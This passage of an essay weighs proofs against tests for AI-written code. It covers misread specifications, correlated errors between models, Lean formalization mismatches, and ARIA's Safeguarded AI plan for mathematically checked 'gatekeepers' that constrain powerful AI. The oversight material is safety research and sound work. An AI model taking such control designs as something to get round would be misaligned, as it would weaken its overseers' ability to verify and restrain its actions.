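Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, want AI developers to be graded on proofs as well. Suppose a bug affects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs and testers draw $k$ inputs at random. The faulty program passes every test with probability

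$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

A program with a bug that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. Amrollahi and colleagues expect benchmarks to shape training, so models graded only on tests may learn to write code without learning to prove anything about it.

To show that proofs can cover real software, researchers formalized six bugs that developers had already fixed in popular Python libraries. One was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that lists the ways to rearrange a list so that no item keeps its place. The function compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, so when given [1, 0], it accepted the same list unchanged. SymPy's tests missed this, but the old code fails the specification "every accepted rearrangement moves every item", and the corrected code meets it.

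That specification is weak, because a function that accepted nothing would also meet it. Amrollahi and colleagues chose it deliberately to separate a known bug from its fix. A developer who writes a specification before anyone has found the bug can't target it this way. They also concede that a model that writes both the specification and the proof could choose a specification that any program satisfies. Their remedy is for experts to review each specification once, when they build the benchmark, and to reuse it for every model tested later. An ordinary software project can't reuse a review this way, because its specification usually serves one program.

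*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats the specification as the main problem. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. A model could prove either program correct against a matching specification, but only the user knows which one they wanted. Lahiri would start with a few tests where the request is most ambiguous and add formal specifications where a project needs more assurance, without insisting on full proofs.

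Others would put more of the effort into testing. A test can run on the real machine, so it can measure things like speed, for which good mathematical models are scarce. A failed test also gives a definite answer, whereas a failed proof may only mean that nobody has found the right argument. Category Labs saw this with its AI agents, which often spent days trying to prove false statements but found counterexamples immediately when asked for them. A team can also prove a simple, slow version of a program correct, then test the fast version against it on random inputs. These are good reasons to test as well as prove, which Amrollahi and colleagues accept. But testing doesn't help with Lahiri's problem, because a tester who has misread the request will expect the wrong answers.

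### Proofs about what an AI does in the world

A more ambitious proposal applies proof to the behavior of AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

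In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model supplies the assumptions $K$, and the safety specification is much closer to a requirement $R$ than to an ordinary software specification. The proof would therefore cover more of the chain than a proof about code does, but it would still depend on $K$.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs are about symbols, not the world. He argued that the threats people most want to rule out involve systems, such as the human body, that nobody can model in enough detail. This is close to Smith's argument about models, and Paulson's reply to Smith applies wherever people can test a model's predictions, as engineers can for a power grid. Nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will react to a chatbot's advice, so Dickson's objection is much stronger there.

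The main attempt to put the idea into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

The programme has since changed course. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, stopped the selection of a team to develop specialized AI for it because he expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the current director, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for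 modeling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use. A firewall handles messages, which a computer can represent exactly, so proving something about it takes fewer assumptions about the physical world than proving something about the grid itself. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, still plans to cover physical systems. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs grow, and is funding tools to help people audit both.

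### When one model writes everything

Suppose a hospital asks for software that warns a nurse if a patient is about to receive more than four grams of paracetamol in a day. The hospital means any period of 24 hours, but the AI model drafting the specification takes "day" to mean a calendar day. The software gives no warning when a patient receives three grams at 10 p.m. and another three at 2 a.m. If the model uses calendar days in the specification, the code and the tests, the proof succeeds and every test passes.

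A second reader might have taken "day" the other way and noticed the conflict. If the first reader misreads a fraction $m$ of requirements, and the checker shares a fraction $s$ of those misreadings, the fraction that passes unnoticed is:

$$\text{unnoticed} = m \times s$$

If the misreading rate $m$ is 10% and an independent checker shares the misreading one time in ten, a misreading goes unnoticed in 1% of cases. If the checker is the same model and shares it six times in ten, the figure is 6%. A checker that bases its understanding on the code shares every misreading, so the figure stays at 10%. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that someone resolves every disagreement correctly. Proving that the code meets the specification doesn't change these results, because both contain the same misreading.

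The difference grows with the size of the project. If a model might misread each of ten requirements independently, the chance that at least one misreading goes unnoticed is about 10% with the independent checker and 46% with the same model.

Researchers often report how strongly two models' errors correlate instead of how often one shares the other's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that connects the two. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at the rate:

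$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The table applies this to two readers who each misread 10% of requirements, assuming that whenever both misread one, they do so in the same way:

| Correlation | Both misread | Share of the first reader's misreadings that the second shares |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 33% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 60% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 between the answers of 15 open-weight models that judged simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". If the correlation were similar when models read requirements, two models would let about 3% of misreadings through.

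By the same formula, a more accurate checker can help more than a less correlated one. At a correlation of 0.56, halving both error rates to 5% halves the unnoticed misreadings to about 3%, while cutting the correlation by 0.1 reduces them by less than one percentage point. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one reading method, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

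A checker can also miss more faults when it has already seen the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for tasks from three benchmarks and kept faulty programs that passed at least half of the reference tests. The models also wrote their own tests. Those written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the difference.

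Writing the tests first therefore improves detection with little effort, but it still left three-quarters of these faults undetected, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues had picked faults that were hard to expose. The improvement is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that models shown a faulty program often write a specification that fits the fault.

### How often models make the same mistakes

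The figure of six in ten resembles an often-quoted result from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

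This 60% can't be used directly as $s$, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, it matches only 30% of the first model's wrong answers.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often in specialist subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

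Evidence about programs is more relevant to specifications. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

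Voting helped groups from a single model less than it helped mixed groups, but the single-model groups solved more problems (94% versus 91%), probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed an initial screening. This is another sign that a checker's accuracy can matter more than its independence.

Even programs written by different AI coding tools often fail on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 missile-interceptor experiment with AI and compared pairs in which both programs failed on at least one input. Among pairs from different tools, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) among pairs from the same tool.

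The evidence is mixed on whether better models will make this problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from stronger models failed on more distinctive inputs, although each strong model still tended to repeat its own failures. The tasks may explain the difference, since a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. The models in both studies are also weaker than the best available in December 2026.

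None of these studies measured how often models misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. Nogueira and colleagues used contest problems partly because their wording is precise. The overlap in their study was larger on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value. People often leave such cases out of a requirement, so the overlap may also be larger when models misread requirements.

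### Theorem statements that missed the problem

The best public record of AI proving incorrectly formalized statements comes from mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, started at Google DeepMind, of which 1,642 are open problems. People with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have still fixed 291 cases in which the formal statement didn't capture the intended one, or about one for every 26 statements in the collection.

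At least 83% of the errors arose in translation, where the English was accurate and explicit but the Lean version wasn't faithful to it. In other cases, the English itself was incomplete. When people tried to formalize Problem 978 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, they found that its wording had left out several necessary conditions, including that a number $k$ must be greater than 3 and can't be a power of two.

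AI provers regularly run on the whole collection of open problems, searching for proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, they mostly find that the formal statement misstated the problem, so the AI's proof is valid but doesn't solve the intended problem.

On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of Erdős Problem 728 by Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem was vaguely worded at the time, and it was unclear whether the version Aristotle proved was the one Erdős had meant. This doubt did not depend on any mistake in the proof. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) describes the eventual result as an answer to a strengthened version that people interpret as the intended question.

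Other mismatches were less harmful. The formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 contained an extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof also covered the intended problem. The AI prover in *h1* (2026) proved eight statements from the collection, two of them only after their wording was corrected.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when DeepMind searched for solutions to Erdős problems, it judged only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions "meaningfully correct". Many of the others may simply have been wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often a correct proof answered the wrong question.

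Fixing the statement before anyone has a proof helps a great deal. OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes, so readers didn't have to wonder whether the prover had chosen a convenient version. They could also see that the proof established two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, the two that allow an outside force.

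### Why a theorem is easier to check than a program

Stating a famous conjecture often takes only a few lines of Lean, and many mathematicians already know what it should mean. Most of the terms in those lines come from a library that thousands of other proofs use. The lines can still depend on a lot of other code, since the collection needed 251 files of definitions and supporting results that the standard library lacked. But a mistake in a shared definition has a good chance of causing a problem elsewhere that someone will notice.

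A software specification may have only one user and no history. The people who understand the need, such as nurses, usually can't read the notation, and the engineers who can read it may never have given a patient paracetamol. A requirement with thousands of cases, such as the rules for railway workers' pay, also needs a long specification.

Theorems about numbers need no assumptions about the physical world, so an expert who reads the statement and its definitions has seen everything the proof depends on, apart from the checker and its axioms. For software, the expert would also have to judge the equipment and the users.

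If an AI quickly proves a conjecture that people have failed to prove for 50 years, the surprise leads experts to check the statement first. Most software proofs are supposed to be unsurprising, so an easy proof of a weak specification looks the same as an easy proof of a good one.

Cryptography and compilers come closest to mathematics because they have published standards, but even there, specification errors like those in libcrux can go unnoticed.

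### Approving a short statement

One safeguard is to have a person approve a short top-level property and leave the rest to AI. Category Labs' 2025 proof is an example of such a property. Its network accepts transactions before executing them, so a sender's account might be empty by the time a fee is due, which could halt the system. The property is that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. People who know the business can judge this property without reading the proof.

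Someone could approve the same property without noticing what the specification leaves out. A network that accepted no transactions would satisfy it, just as software that never enabled reverse thrust would satisfy a rule against using it in flight. An internal review at Category Labs later found that the system was canceling some transactions unnecessarily. The company says it would have avoided this if it had also proved that the system cancels a transaction only when a future fee is at risk. The specification did not include that property, so nobody could have checked it for mistakes.

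A person can also approve a short statement that is wrong. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment judged fewer than half of such statements correctly. Lahiri describes a specification, labeled "strong" by expert reviewers, for finding the items that two lists share. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. An automatic check exposed the gap by altering correct answers and testing whether the specification rejected them. Across the whole set, such checks found three mislabeled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

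These cases suggest that reviewers should see examples of what a specification allows along with its text. But to measure how many errors approval prevents, a study would need to compare projects with and without it.

### Asking the user about examples

TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri helped develop, asks questions instead of presenting a specification. It works like this:

1. The user describes a program in English, and a model writes several candidate programs and tests.
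2. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different answers.
3. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible answer, and the user says whether the answer is right, wrong or undefined.
4. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the user's reply, and keeps the approved tests for later use.

If a user requests a program that removes duplicates, TiCoder might prompt the user to confirm whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]. The user can answer without formal notation, and one answer rules out many programs at once.

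This safeguard has the clearest measured effect. In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and found the work less demanding. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and measured judgments about code rather than about formal specifications.

The method depends on the candidates disagreeing. If every candidate uses calendar days for the paracetamol limit, nothing prompts TiCoder to generate a question about two doses on either side of midnight. Correlated errors therefore weaken this safeguard, just as they weaken a second opinion. Adding questions about boundaries, such as midnight or an empty list, would help even when the candidates agree.

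### Drafting specifications separately

A second model can write its own specification from the English requirement without seeing the first model's specification. A prover can then try to show that the two are equivalent, and an input on which they differ may reveal an ambiguous phrase in the requirement.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments on code and tests. Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest that the second drafter shouldn't see the code, and Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that it should be a different model. Voting still helped in Ron and colleagues' experiment, so separate drafts can be useful without being fully independent. But voting suits specifications less well. If two drafts use calendar days and one uses 24 hours, the majority is wrong, and the project team needs to ask someone at the hospital to resolve the disagreement.

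A person who knows the need firsthand is probably a better choice than another model to write a second draft of the specification, even if that person writes only a dozen examples. Nurses have seen patients receive doses at two in the morning, so they may avoid a mistake that several models share. People also make correlated mistakes, as the student programmers did in 1986, but a nurse and a language model learned about medicine in very different ways.

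### Watching assumptions in use

Approval, questions and separate drafts all happen before the software runs. Ammann also wants systems to check during operation whether their observations fit the mathematical model behind the proof, and to flag any that don't.

In the elevator example, the proof assumes that the car coasts 8 inches after the motor stops. With an extra sensor, the controller could measure the actual distance at every stop and call for maintenance once that distance reached 9 inches. The brake would wear out gradually, so engineers would have time to repair it before passengers faced a four-inch step.

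At Warsaw, a monitor would have had much less time. It could have detected that only one landing gear was compressed, but the pilots needed reverse thrust within those nine seconds, and the monitor would also have needed a safe way to respond. Automatically enabling reverse thrust whenever the sensors disagree could be catastrophic in the air.

Monitoring also works only if somebody has written the assumption down and found a way to measure it. It would help with the worn brake but not with the meaning of "day", because it would detect nothing unusual when the paracetamol software failed to warn the nurse. Reports from nurses about missing warnings would be more useful for that error. The programme's plan gives no measurements of how many failures such monitoring prevents.

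### Cheaper checks

AI also makes it easier to look for mistakes in specifications. In June 2026, Category Labs tested this use of AI on an old bug that had crashed a computer on its test network. The company had proved its design correct, but the code made an assumption about account balances that the design didn't. In repeated trials, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find the bug when given the code and a description of the design. When given a formal specification of the code and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a faulty argument. Category Labs then asked it to look for a counterexample to the specification, and it found the bug.

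These were a few trials on one bug, but they support the order of work the company has adopted. It writes the property, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design, and asks again before attempting the proof. The maintainers of the Lean collection use AI provers in a similar way, because an unexpected proof or disproof often exposes a badly written statement. In CLEVER, agents found 80 faulty reference specifications that people had missed.

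Gorbett and colleagues offer another easy check that needs no answer key. They ask a model about a claim and its opposite separately. If it accepts both, it is wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. A project could likewise ask separately whether a specification allows a certain output and whether it forbids it. In the models' text answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. The check missed the rest because the models were consistently wrong, as they would be if they always read "day" as a calendar day.

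Quick checks therefore work best when the right answer is already written down, in an English requirement, a published standard or a set of examples. They can also help with requirements that nobody has written down if the AI suggests possibilities. It could list 20 properties that the hospital might want, including a limit that applies across midnight, and a nurse might recognize the important one more easily than think of it unprompted. But each suggestion takes some of the nurse's time, and a list of 2,000 would be of little use, so Lahiri wants researchers to find ways to rank questions by how many bugs the answers are likely to prevent.
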